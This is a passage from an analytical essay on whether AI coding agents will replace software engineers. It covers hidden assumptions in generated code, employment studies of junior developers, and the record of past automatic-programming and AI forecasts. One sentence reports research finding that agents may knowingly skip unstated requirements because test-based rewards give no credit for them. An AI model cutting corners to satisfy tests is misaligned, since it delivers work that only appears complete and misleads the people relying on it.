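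Matt Welsh, whose January 2023 essay provoked Hüttel's reply, goes much further. In a talk that May, *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), he said that fifty years of research on programming languages had done nothing to improve matters, because people still had to write, maintain and understand programs, and are bad at all three. Automatic memory management alone shows that this is an exaggeration. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in Communications of the ACM, presents his positive case. Welsh expects people to instruct computers as they would ask a friend to pick up some grapefruit, without giving step-by-step instructions. He thinks describing this as translating English into code misses the point, because an intelligent machine doesn't need to be programmed. He adds that even a roomful of Turing Award winners could not write a program that summarises articles,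 which language models do every day.

The example of summaries shows that a trained model can replace some programs, including ones that nobody knew how to write, but that doesn't mean models will replace most software. A cash machine has to deduct exactly what it dispenses every time, so a bank has good reason to want ordinary code for that, whether a person or a model writes it. The grapefruit example is better evidence for the claim that a knowledgeable helper needs few instructions, but mistakes are easy to see there, because anyone would notice if the friend came home with lemons.

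### Guesses that nobody notices

Anything a model adds to a request is a guess, and a wrong guess in software can stay hidden for years. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examines a request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical model's answer stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break, and kept session records in memory, so they would vanish when the program stopped. The request mentioned neither choice, and this "working-but-wrong" code, as Wu calls it, would pass a test that only tried logging in.

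Even very simple requests leave some choices to the model. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code that returned the numbers' positions rather than the numbers themselves. The code returned an empty list if no pair existed, where another programmer might have reported an error. Wu found two to five hidden assumptions in every program written for a set of 180 deliberately ambiguous tasks.

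More recent studies show agents acting on bad guesses. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents that managed running software sometimes acted on the wrong target when an instruction left the target unclear. *BASIS* (2026) examined 47 real coding requests that were incomplete or mistaken, and found that agents followed about 47% of them literally and recognised and closed the gap in only 19%. Training may contribute to the problem. *TestJack* (2026) points out that an agent may recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it, because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover.

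Human programmers also make unstated choices. Anyone who receives Wu's login request has to decide how to store the passwords, and few would tell the client what they chose. The objection therefore supports making the guesses visible rather than returning to formal specifications. Balzer and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1977. They expected a machine to misunderstand people at times but to be more methodical than a human intermediary. It could ask the user whenever a sentence had two readings, record every assumption and restate the specification for the user to check.

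Wu's system follows part of that plan. It produces a list of assumptions along with the code, and if the developer replaces MD5 with a safer method, for example, it rewrites only the lines that depend on that choice. The best set-up with open-source models scored 0.66 at listing the right decisions, where 1 means that it missed none and invented none. Agents could instead ask first, and *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether they can clarify a client's incomplete requirements before they build new software.

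Both remedies depend on someone who can judge the answers. A security engineer will see "MD5" on the list and reject it at once, while a shop owner who has never heard of it will probably accept it. The objection is therefore stronger against the promise that end users can do without experts than against the forecast that models will do most of what programmers do now. Better models should also make fewer mistakes of this kind, since storing passwords safely is standard practice and the training data is full of advice about it. Mistakes about what one client wants are harder to prevent through training. To avoid those, an agent has to ask, or have access to the emails and old code that a human colleague would have used to work it out.

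### Whether a prompt is one more program

Sceptics also reply that a prompt is just a program in a still higher-level language. Rich and Waters would have partly agreed. They expected that people would have to write, debug and maintain the input to any automatic system with care, whatever they called it. Spreadsheets had let office workers get results without a programmer, but maintaining a complicated one was much like maintaining a program. They predicted that automatic programming would be less like a self-cleaning oven than a vacuum cleaner, which saves a lot of effort but needs somebody to push it.

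A programming language has rules that determine what each program does. Two correct FORTRAN compilers may produce different machine instructions from the same program, but the results should agree. Two runs of the same prompt can produce one login system that stores passwords safely and another that doesn't, and both do what the prompt asked. Barstow noticed in 1984 that informal specifications allow programs that behave differently, all of which a specialist might accept. If the model's randomness were removed, the user would get the same code each time but would still have no rule for working out beforehand what that code would do. A new version of the model could also change the result. Yang and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

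So the comparison with higher-level languages is misleading. It understates what is new, because no compiler ever supplied a requirement that the programmer had forgotten. It also makes prompts sound more dependable than they are. Balzer and colleagues hoped that people would maintain software by editing the short informal specification and having the machine produce the formal version again. This is risky with a language model, because regenerating a program like their message system would involve dozens of new decisions, and some could come out differently in parts that nobody meant to change. It is safer to keep the code and ask the agent to alter one part of it, but then a person or another agent has to be able to read the code and check the change.

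## The view that history bears on jobs more than on capability

A third group of writers expects software engineers to stay employed because somebody has to decide what an agent should change and check the result. This view is compatible with today's forecasts of what agents will be able to do. These writers think the survival of programming jobs is weak evidence against those forecasts, because programmers could have kept their jobs even if every earlier tool had worked as advertised. They consider it stronger evidence against predictions that the occupation will disappear.

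### Deciding, executing and delivering

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue this at length in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). They divide software work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning it. Executing means designing and implementing the program. Delivering means testing, integrating and maintaining it, and answering for the result. If an online shop wants to offer refunds, for example, somebody decides whether to refund the delivery charge, somebody writes the code, and somebody makes sure that no customer is refunded twice. Engineers move back and forth between these layers. Deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code and the business.

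Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has already compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged. They cite a 2019 paper that found developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. By Brooks's arithmetic, eliminating the coding would make the whole job 1.1 times as fast at the low end of that range and almost 2.6 times as fast at the high end.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They report that agents multiplied the lines of code by eight but led to only 30% more releases of finished software. They seem to have combined two results. According to IT Brew, agents that edit code alongside the developer raised the number of lines by 741% and releases by 20%. The 30% is the combined effect of all the tools,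 including autonomous agents, which raised the number of saved changes by 180%. If anything, the correction widens the gap between writing and releasing. The gap shows that something other than writing code held developers back while they used those tools, but not that better tools could never help with the rest.

Several companies have cited AI when announcing job cuts, but Narayanan and Kapoor found another explanation in every case they examined. Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, gave AI as the reason for cutting 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap's chief executive also cited AI when the company laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. When the press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to AI in May, the chief executive said AI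 had nothing to do with them.

Official filings in New York State provide similar evidence. Companies there must give notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box for automation. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had, and its cuts affected 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers in all the filings. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may be under-reporting.

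The shortage of AI layoffs is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect few layoffs at this stage whether or not AI was reducing the demand for engineers. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, dismissing people costs severance pay and loses what they know about the company, so a firm that needs fewer engineers will usually hire fewer and wait for others to leave. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had introduced and 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that executives believe misleading stories. They may be right, but the 21% still cut jobs because of a forecast about AI.

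### Why more capability might not remove the outer layers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to make more and more decisions without reducing the number left to people. They argue that once any company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives an advantage over competitors, so people move on to harder decisions. Software also keeps getting more complex, and they see no limit to this.

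When programmers no longer had to manage memory, they spent their time on other things. But the argument that people will again move on to harder decisions assumes that there will always be some decision they make better than the machine. If an AI chose a company's products better than its managers could, the company would have no reason to give the managers a harder version of the same choice. We also can't infer from the argument how many people the remaining decisions would occupy.

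Their argument about delivery rests on accountability. Today's AI is so unreliable, they write, that shipping important code without fully testing and understanding it would threaten a company's existence. Even if AI became reliable, people could still choose to keep humans responsible through professional norms, liability law and regulation. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but has to keep the machine under control.

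The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile. Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on AI's capability are not why the outer layers have resisted it, but unreliability is such a limit, and it may shrink. The claim about law and norms avoids this problem because it concerns what people will allow. But laws and norms protect fewer jobs than they might seem to. If a rule required a human to answer for every release, one engineer signing for work that used to take twenty would satisfy it.

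Willison (2026), a developer who otherwise praises the essay, reports that AI already helps him with deciding and verifying too. He thinks his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problems and his agents' solutions to them.

### Elastic demand

The number of engineers also depends on how much software people buy. Demand is elastic if a fall in price leads to a more than proportional rise in purchases, and inelastic if the rise is less than proportional. Suppose companies buy 100 programs a year and each takes 10 months of one person's work, for a total of 1,000 months. Then suppose a new tool halves both the work per program and the price.

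| Programs bought after the price halves | Work per program | Total work | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 months | 750 months | Inelastic |
| 200 | 5 months | 1,000 months | On the borderline |
| 300 | 5 months | 1,500 months | Elastic |

If *e* is the elasticity, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2ᵉ and total work by 2ᵉ⁻¹, so work grows when *e* is greater than 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly elastic, unlike demand for food. People can eat only so much, so when machines made farming more productive, farms needed far fewer workers. The amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, by their estimate, and a modern car runs about a hundred million lines of code. Rich and Waters expected this growth as early as 1992, before most of today's software jobs existed.

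Elastic demand in the past doesn't guarantee it for the next halving. Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve, say in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that it isn't clear in advance whether demand will be elastic. They think employment is more likely to grow in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one result that suggests a limit. In the mobile-app part of the GitHub study, developers released more apps, but people didn't use the apps any more than before. Apps compete for users' time, which doesn't increase when software gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more room for growth in business software, which can take over tasks that people now do by hand.

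### Programmers and developers since 1995

In *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the economist Brad DeLong traces the growth of the profession in the United States from 80,000 coders in 1965 to 500,000 computer programmers in 1995 and 2.5 million people in 2025. The 2025 figure combines 2.25 million software developers and 250,000 computer programmers.

The recent total is about right. Crane and Soto use the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, in which software developers made up 1.369% of employment in 2022 and computer programmers 0.288%. With about 158 million people employed, that is roughly 2.16 million developers and 455,000 programmers, or 2.6 million together. The survey's count of programmers is much higher than DeLong's, perhaps because the data are three years older or because people describe their own jobs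 loosely.

The 1995 figure is harder to check. DeLong gives no source for it, and the official categories have changed since. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the Bureau of Labor Statistics began tracking programming separately from software engineering over two decades ago, but that was still well after 1995. A 1995 count of "computer programmers" may include people a later survey would call developers and leave out people who designed software under a title such as systems analyst. If it left out many people, the real growth was less than fivefold, though probably still large.

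By DeLong's figures, the number of people with the title "computer programmer" fell by half over the same thirty years. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the category covers people who only execute, and pays much less than software engineering. A forecaster who said in 1995 that programmers were disappearing would have been partly right about the job title but badly wrong about the number of people who build software.

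In DeLong's account, the programmer of 1995 turned a fairly well-specified business need into code, spent much of the day on things like memory and file handling, and had little to do with the program once it was running. Today's developer chooses and connects existing services, and may get a call at night when one fails. Workers whom nobody counts as programmers also now do much of what people would once have called programming. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL all came with hopes of opening programming to everyone and that "it never happened." Office workers build spreadsheets, which suggests that it partly did happen, and the profession still grew.

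Growth on this scale doesn't prove that better tools created the jobs. Computers became cheap and the internet arrived in the same period, and both would have increased the demand for software even if nobody had improved a programming language. Crane and Soto use bank tellers to show how a total can mislead. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, yet the number of tellers stayed flat from about 1980, partly because cheaper branches led banks to open more. There would have been far more tellers if they had kept their share of the growing banking workforce, so the machines did replace tellers, but the growth of banking hid it.

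### If the tool also decides

The main reply to the historical argument is that every earlier tool left the decisions to people. A compiler made programmers more valuable because it was useless without a programmer. An agent that worked out what the customer needed, built it and maintained it would not have this effect.

The example of the 100 programs assumed that each program still takes five months of somebody's time. If agents took over most of the outer layers too, and a program needed only half a month of human work, companies would have to buy 20 times as many programs as before to employ the same number of people. If programs needed no human work, companies would meet extra demand by running more agents, without hiring more engineers.

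So the record on jobs is less separate from the question of capability than the third view suggests. The more likely someone thinks it is that agents will soon handle vague requests as well as a good engineer does, the less the profession's survival so far should reassure them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that automation has eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. Others, such as the telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped needing the service. This record is a good reason to doubt that any particular occupation will vanish. But an occupation can lose most of its workers without vanishing, as farming did, and most programmers would care about that nearly as much.

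### Junior developers

If displacement has begun, it should appear first among people whose work is mostly execution, and several studies have looked for it among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, and rose by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the change among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring.

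Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't establish that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, partly predates ChatGPT, and is smaller in national surveys. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) points out that exposed entry-level jobs started to weaken in early 2022, when interest rates were rising and companies were correcting their pandemic hiring. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, also found that vacancies for junior developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers after ChatGPT's release, with no such fall in mechanical engineering.

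Firms that use AI differ in other ways from firms that don't, which makes it hard to isolate AI's effect on hiring. A June 2026 analysis of over 21,500 American companies by the payments firm Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs found that heavy spenders on AI increased their staff by about 10% and their junior hiring by about 12%, as 商傳媒's *ChatGPT衝擊* (2026) reports. Firms that were already growing may have been quicker to buy AI, so AI may not have caused these increases.

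Raymond and Dillon designed their study, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), to avoid this problem. They followed 5,414 large firms, which employ 38% of American programmers, from January 2021 to June 2025. All already stored their code with GitHub, and each had a date for its next contract review. GitHub began selling its coding assistant, Copilot, to large companies in January 2023. Large companies can buy new software much more easily at a scheduled review, so firms with early reviews tended to get Copilot sooner. The dates were set before Copilot went on sale, so they probably had nothing to do with the firms' hiring plans.

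A year after its review, a firm was 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still awaiting review, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five. Raymond and Dillon estimate that, if those firms account for the whole drop, they hired 29% fewer technical workers a quarter. Their hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with no clear change for experienced ones. The firms didn't lose or dismiss noticeably more people, and their total technical staff hardly changed.

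Two checks support the design. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after the later reviews, whereas a general hiring freeze would have reduced it.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the 29% figure runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, so it includes no effect. The 7.6% difference between reviewed and unreviewed firms and the contrast between junior coding jobs and other technical work are more certain. Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute between a tenth and half of that to Copilot, depending on the assumptions. Applicants whom these firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does little to promote the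 product.

Other evidence suggests a slowdown rather than a collapse. A Danish study cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that AI adoption was not the main reason employment fell among young workers there. In the United States, Crane and Soto found that employment in coding-heavy jobs, a broad group of about 5.8 million people, grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. After adjusting for conditions in the industries that employ these workers, they estimate that annual growth was about 3 percentage points lower, or about 500,000 fewer jobs after three years than there would otherwise have been. They don't conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs. Many of the people affected would have found other work, and a 2022 change in the tax treatment of research spending may also have discouraged firms from hiring developers.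 Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that software vacancies were recovering by October 2026, led by senior and AI-related roles.

Narayanan and Kapoor's three layers can account for much of this. Junior engineers mostly implement what others specify, while experienced ones also design systems and are accountable for them, so a tool that reduces execution work would reduce junior hiring first. But engineers gain their experience in junior jobs, so a profession that stops hiring beginners will eventually shrink. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a shortage of senior engineers might lead firms to hire juniors again. They also note that Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions during their study, and that agents that can carry out whole tasks could start to replace more experienced engineers too.

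## What past forecasters said and how they fared

People who defend today's forecasts usually grant the sceptics' first premise, that since the 1950s people have expected one technique after another to take over most programming. But an expectation can count as a clearly failed forecast only if it was specific enough to check and had a date. Many of the best-known ones don't meet that standard. For example, in *The Extinction of the Programming Species* (2004), Goff compared programmers to blacksmiths and expected them to die out "in relatively short order". Programmers are still at work, but Goff didn't give a date by which they would be gone.

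The ten forecasts below come from people who expected machines to take over programming, or intellectual work in general.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul Gorn, researcher at a US Army test site, 1940s | A computer can punch program tapes from short codes | None | Came true: assemblers do this |
| IBM's FORTRAN team (vendor), 1954 | Coding and debugging will virtually disappear | None | Narrowly true of coding, false of debugging |
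| Supporters of COBOL, about 1960 | Managers will read programs and perhaps write them | None | Managers don't write COBOL |
| Herbert Simon, researcher, 1960 | Machines will be technically able to do any human work | 1980 | Failed |
| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1962 | An intelligent machine will design a better one | 1978 | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky, researcher, 1967 | The problem of AI will be "substantially solved" | One generation | Failed |
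| James Martin, consultant, about 1981 | Business staff will develop applications without programmers | None | Narrowly true of simple applications |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project (government), 1982 | Machines will reason in logic and converse in near-natural language | 1992 | Failed on conversation |
| CASE vendors, late 1980s | Tools will generate complete applications from diagrams | None | Companies still needed programmers |
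| Max Goff, commentator, 2004 | Programmers will become extinct | "Relatively short order" | No sign of it in 2025 |

Some of these rows depend on memory. Parnas described Gorn's paper about forty years after Gorn wrote it, and the Army had kept the paper classified for a while. Gorelik and Turkovic were writing in 2026 about the hopes for COBOL and CASE. People looking back on a disappointment may remember the promise as bolder than it was.

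Only four of the ten forecasts have a deadline, and Simon, Good and Minsky were writing about intelligence in general. The Fifth Generation project comes nearest to a dated forecast of automatic programming, because its supporters hoped that users would only have to state how inputs and outputs relate. In 1992, when the project's ten years ran out, Rich and Waters still judged natural-language conversation to be far beyond AI's abilities. But the project was a research plan, and a government can reasonably fund a plan that it thinks might fail.

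### Promises that partly came true

IBM's report announcing FORTRAN contained several forecasts, which fared differently. It predicted that a FORTRAN program would run about as fast as the same program coded by hand. Backus later admitted that the team wrote this "on the basis more of faith than of knowledge". The team believed that programmers might well reject the system if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones. The report also predicted that the compiler would sometimes use lengthy techniques that a human coder would have neither the time nor the inclination to apply, and Backus says it did. IBM also expected many more people to be able to use its computer, and Rich and Waters agree that FORTRAN dramatically increased the number of scientists who could do so without hiring a programmer.

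The promise about debugging failed. In 1985 Parnas observed that programmers spent at least as much time testing and correcting a program as writing it. That also undermines IBM's forecast that solving a problem would cost less than half as much, since IBM had reached that figure by assuming that coding and debugging would cost nothing.

Others besides IBM expected computers to take over debugging as well as coding. *Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), notes for a summer course at MIT, divides the work into eight steps, from analysing the problem to analysing the results. It classes coding, typing and debugging as "essentially routine operations" that a computer could in principle take over. "Coding" here meant turning a finished plan into instructions for the machine, and compilers soon did most of that. Debugging proved much less routine, because a programmer who finds a wrong result has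 to work out whether the mistake is in the instructions or in the plan.

Forecasters such as James Martin, in *Application Development Without Programmers*, were right that more people would make computers do what they wanted, but wrong if they thought that professionals would have less to do as a result. In 1986 Brooks reported that people routinely used spreadsheets and simple database systems for many jobs that would once have needed a custom COBOL program. Many of these users could not have written a program. COBOL itself had a similar history. Gorelik points out that managers never took it up, but plenty of people who would not have called themselves programmers ended up writing some code.

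### Simon, Minsky and Good in context

The most quoted old forecasts are about AI as a whole. Muehlhauser (2016) read many of them in their original context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to distrust current predictions. He found that the hype was real and probably peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

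Simon famously predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Gorelik dates the prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser quotes it from a 1960 essay, which makes the deadline 1980. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains that the editors of a business school's anniversary volume had asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Simon based his answer on comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do what they are relatively best at. A manager who types faster than the secretary should still leave the typing to the secretary if the manager's lead in managing is greater. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and solving some kinds of problems that have no set procedure.

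Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting machines with general human-level intelligence, and Langlois thinks the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". The context shows that Simon was not predicting mass unemployment, since comparative advantage would leave people with jobs even if machines could do everything. It does less to defend his technical claim, because he distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would pay to have them do. He claimed that they would be able to do everything, and in 1980 they could not.

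Simon's later writing supports this verdict for programming. In *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent* (1986), he noted that compilers still did not handle situations presented in unstructured form. He expected that software engineers would have to work with AI researchers or reinvent AI themselves.

Another of Simon's remarks mentions programmers directly. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Willison quotes, dates it to the 1960s. In Ng's abridged version, Simon thought the occupation was "far more likely" to become extinct than "all-powerful", and added that "more and more, computers will program themselves". Ng cites this as a forecast that discouraged people from learning to code. But the first part only compares two outcomes, so Simon could have written it even if he thought both were unlikely. The second part describes a trend with no date or end point, and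 it arguably came true with compilers.

Minsky probably never made the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied it at the time, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The reporter, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. A more reliable example of Minsky's overconfidence is the forecast he published in 1967 that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines.

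Good's forecasts are the oldest of the ten to concern machines that improve AI. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed this would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that people could then have such a machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. By 1962 his date for this was 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved 16 years later in the space of eight years, and even the latest of these dates passed without such a machine.

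Other experts were more cautious. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, told the same panel that attempts to simulate thought had achieved only qualified success so far, and that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a different type of computer. Muehlhauser considers Shannon's expectations reasonable even in hindsight.

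The earliest survey, from 1972, polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The field as a whole did not share Simon's or Good's timetable, but it was still too optimistic, since more than half expected such machines by 2022.

### What the boom of the 1980s was about

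People who recount the history of AI often describe the early 1980s as repeating the same mistake. In those years companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, worked out which components customers' orders needed at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

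Muehlhauser thinks this enthusiasm was mainly about profitable systems for narrow tasks, though he found the evidence mixed and the Fifth Generation project was more ambitious. Still, the collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from the growth of computing power, not from expert systems. Even a 1982 *Fortune* article that opened by comparing intelligent computers with the Industrial Revolution ended by warning that computer "thought" was many years from rising above "the idiot level".

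Researchers also discounted their own field's promises. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, where senior researchers worried that inflated expectations would end in disaster. The following year, Parnas complained that every discussion of expert systems cited the same success, a program for configuring Digital's VAX computers, and said he had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare. The end of the boom is therefore evidence that companies overestimated expert systems, but little evidence that AI researchers of the 1980s expected computers to program themselves soon.

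### How the sceptics' forecasts fared

The same rule applies to people who predicted that automation would not happen.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers in 1954, according to Backus | Machines can't write efficient programs | None | Wrong by the late 1950s |
| Parnas, 1985 | Research won't make it possible to build the missile-defence software | 2005 | Held, though nobody finished the attempt |
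| Brooks, 1986 | No single development will bring a tenfold gain | 1996 | Held |
| Brooks, 1986 | It is hard to imagine how machines could generate ordinary software from a problem statement | None | Overtaken by language models |
| Rich and Waters, 1992 | The popular vision of automatic programming is "probably unachievable" | None | Undecided, but much less safe than in 1992 |

Programmers in 1954 had good reasons to doubt that an automatic programming system could match a human coder. The systems they knew made a computer five to ten times slower. The new and much faster IBM 704 made the task look harder still, because it performed in hardware the slow arithmetic that had hidden the systems' other inefficiencies. Backus's team showed within a few years that the sceptics were wrong, and by the late 1970s Backus found it difficult to convey to readers how strong the scepticism had been.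 These programmers had discounted a new system because earlier ones disappointed, which is roughly what today's sceptics recommend. One case can't show that discounting is generally a mistake, but popular lists of failed predictions tend to omit this one.

Parnas's 20-year forecast was about missile-defence software, which makes it less relevant to automatic programming. He wrote that he could not build the software even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect "the next 20 years of research" to change this. The United States never deployed the shield that President Reagan had described, so nobody disproved the claim or fully tested it. On automatic programming, Parnas said only that a substantially new kind was unlikely to become practical for such systems, and he set no date. He was also no better than anyone else at predicting his own work. In 1977 he began rewriting a Navy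 program to demonstrate good engineering methods. People expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going after eight.

Brooks's forecast that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade is the best one listed here, because it gives a quantity and a period. CASE tools and repositories of finished components, the main hopes of the next ten years, did not bring such a gain. He also made a hopeful forecast that people seldom quote: a sustained effort to exploit many innovations together should yield a tenfold gain, though he gave no date for it. His prediction that nothing convincing would come of drawing programs as diagrams is harder to judge, because low-code platforms later let people assemble some applications on screen.

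Rich and Waters's judgement looks weaker now that language models can converse and have broad knowledge. But the vision they rejected also required a system to work without human help, and they qualified their judgement with "probably", which allows for an exception.

The sceptics' forecasts with a time limit held, partly because a prediction of no revolution within ten or twenty years is usually safe. Their open-ended forecasts failed, or at least came into doubt, when somebody found a technique that the forecaster had not imagined.

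### Ninety-five predictions about AI

A larger collection of forecasts might show whether past experts predicted better than non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. People often cite their analysis as proof that AI forecasts are worthless, but none of it concerns programming in particular.

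Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% probability. He and Sotala then calculated how far ahead each forecaster was looking. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failed ones. They found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

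The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The 62 "expert" predictions were those marked "expert authority" in a column about how the forecaster had reached the prediction. An expert who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong agreed with the correction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, acknowledged the error publicly and added that Grace could find it only because the data were open.

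Armstrong then compared groups of forecasters by what they did, and they differed a good deal.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, as Armstrong warned, but they suggest that people who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it sooner than AI researchers did.

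The resemblance between current and failed predictions doesn't depend on the misread column, but it is also weak evidence. It compares only how many years ahead people were looking, and by that measure a correct prediction that an invention is 20 years away looks the same as a wrong one made a generation earlier. The failures were also bound to include few distant dates, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. Armstrong and Sotala argue more convincingly that people judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, which forecasters of human-level AI almost never do.

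### Which forecasts survive

Muehlhauser also doubts that the collection represents what people believed. After duplicates and other unsuitable entries were removed, it held 65 individual forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 others (Muehlhauser prints 29, which doesn't fit the total). Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled the original list, and one of the futurists had co-founded the institute. Contractors who knew more people in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

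In a companion review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) reports two further concerns from Grace. People who are optimistic about human-level AI are more likely to work on it, and predictions of its early arrival are more likely to be published. Most early AI publications contained no forecast, so researchers who expected slow progress left little record of that view. The record also leaves out early successes, because people no longer call compilers automatic programming.

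All this makes informed people's past opinions look worse than they were, but it is only a limited reason to trust today's forecasts. If optimists were more likely to publish in 1960, they probably still are. A reader who hears mostly from optimists has a reason to adjust for that, even if past forecasters were no worse than anyone else.

None of the ten forecasts in the first table is a clear, dated and failed prediction by an informed person that was specifically about automatic programming. The count rises to four if we include Simon, Good and Minsky, because a machine able to do nearly all intellectual work could also program, and if we treat the Fifth Generation's plan as a forecast. Vendors' brochures from the 1980s may well contain other examples.

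The sceptics' premise survives in a weaker form. Parnas had heard people call automatic programming the solution to the software problem throughout his career, and Brooks wrote in 1986 that people had been anticipating it for almost 40 years. Both are reliable sources that the hope kept recurring, although it mostly had no deadline. Even a hope without a deadline can count as a disappointment after enough time, as with the hope that managers would write COBOL, which is still unfulfilled after more than sixty years.

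## How far a record of failure should lower a probability

Few of the old forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong, but several waves of tools raised high hopes without replacing programmers. The best-tested method for turning that history into a probability is reference-class forecasting, which predicts a new case from the record of similar ones.

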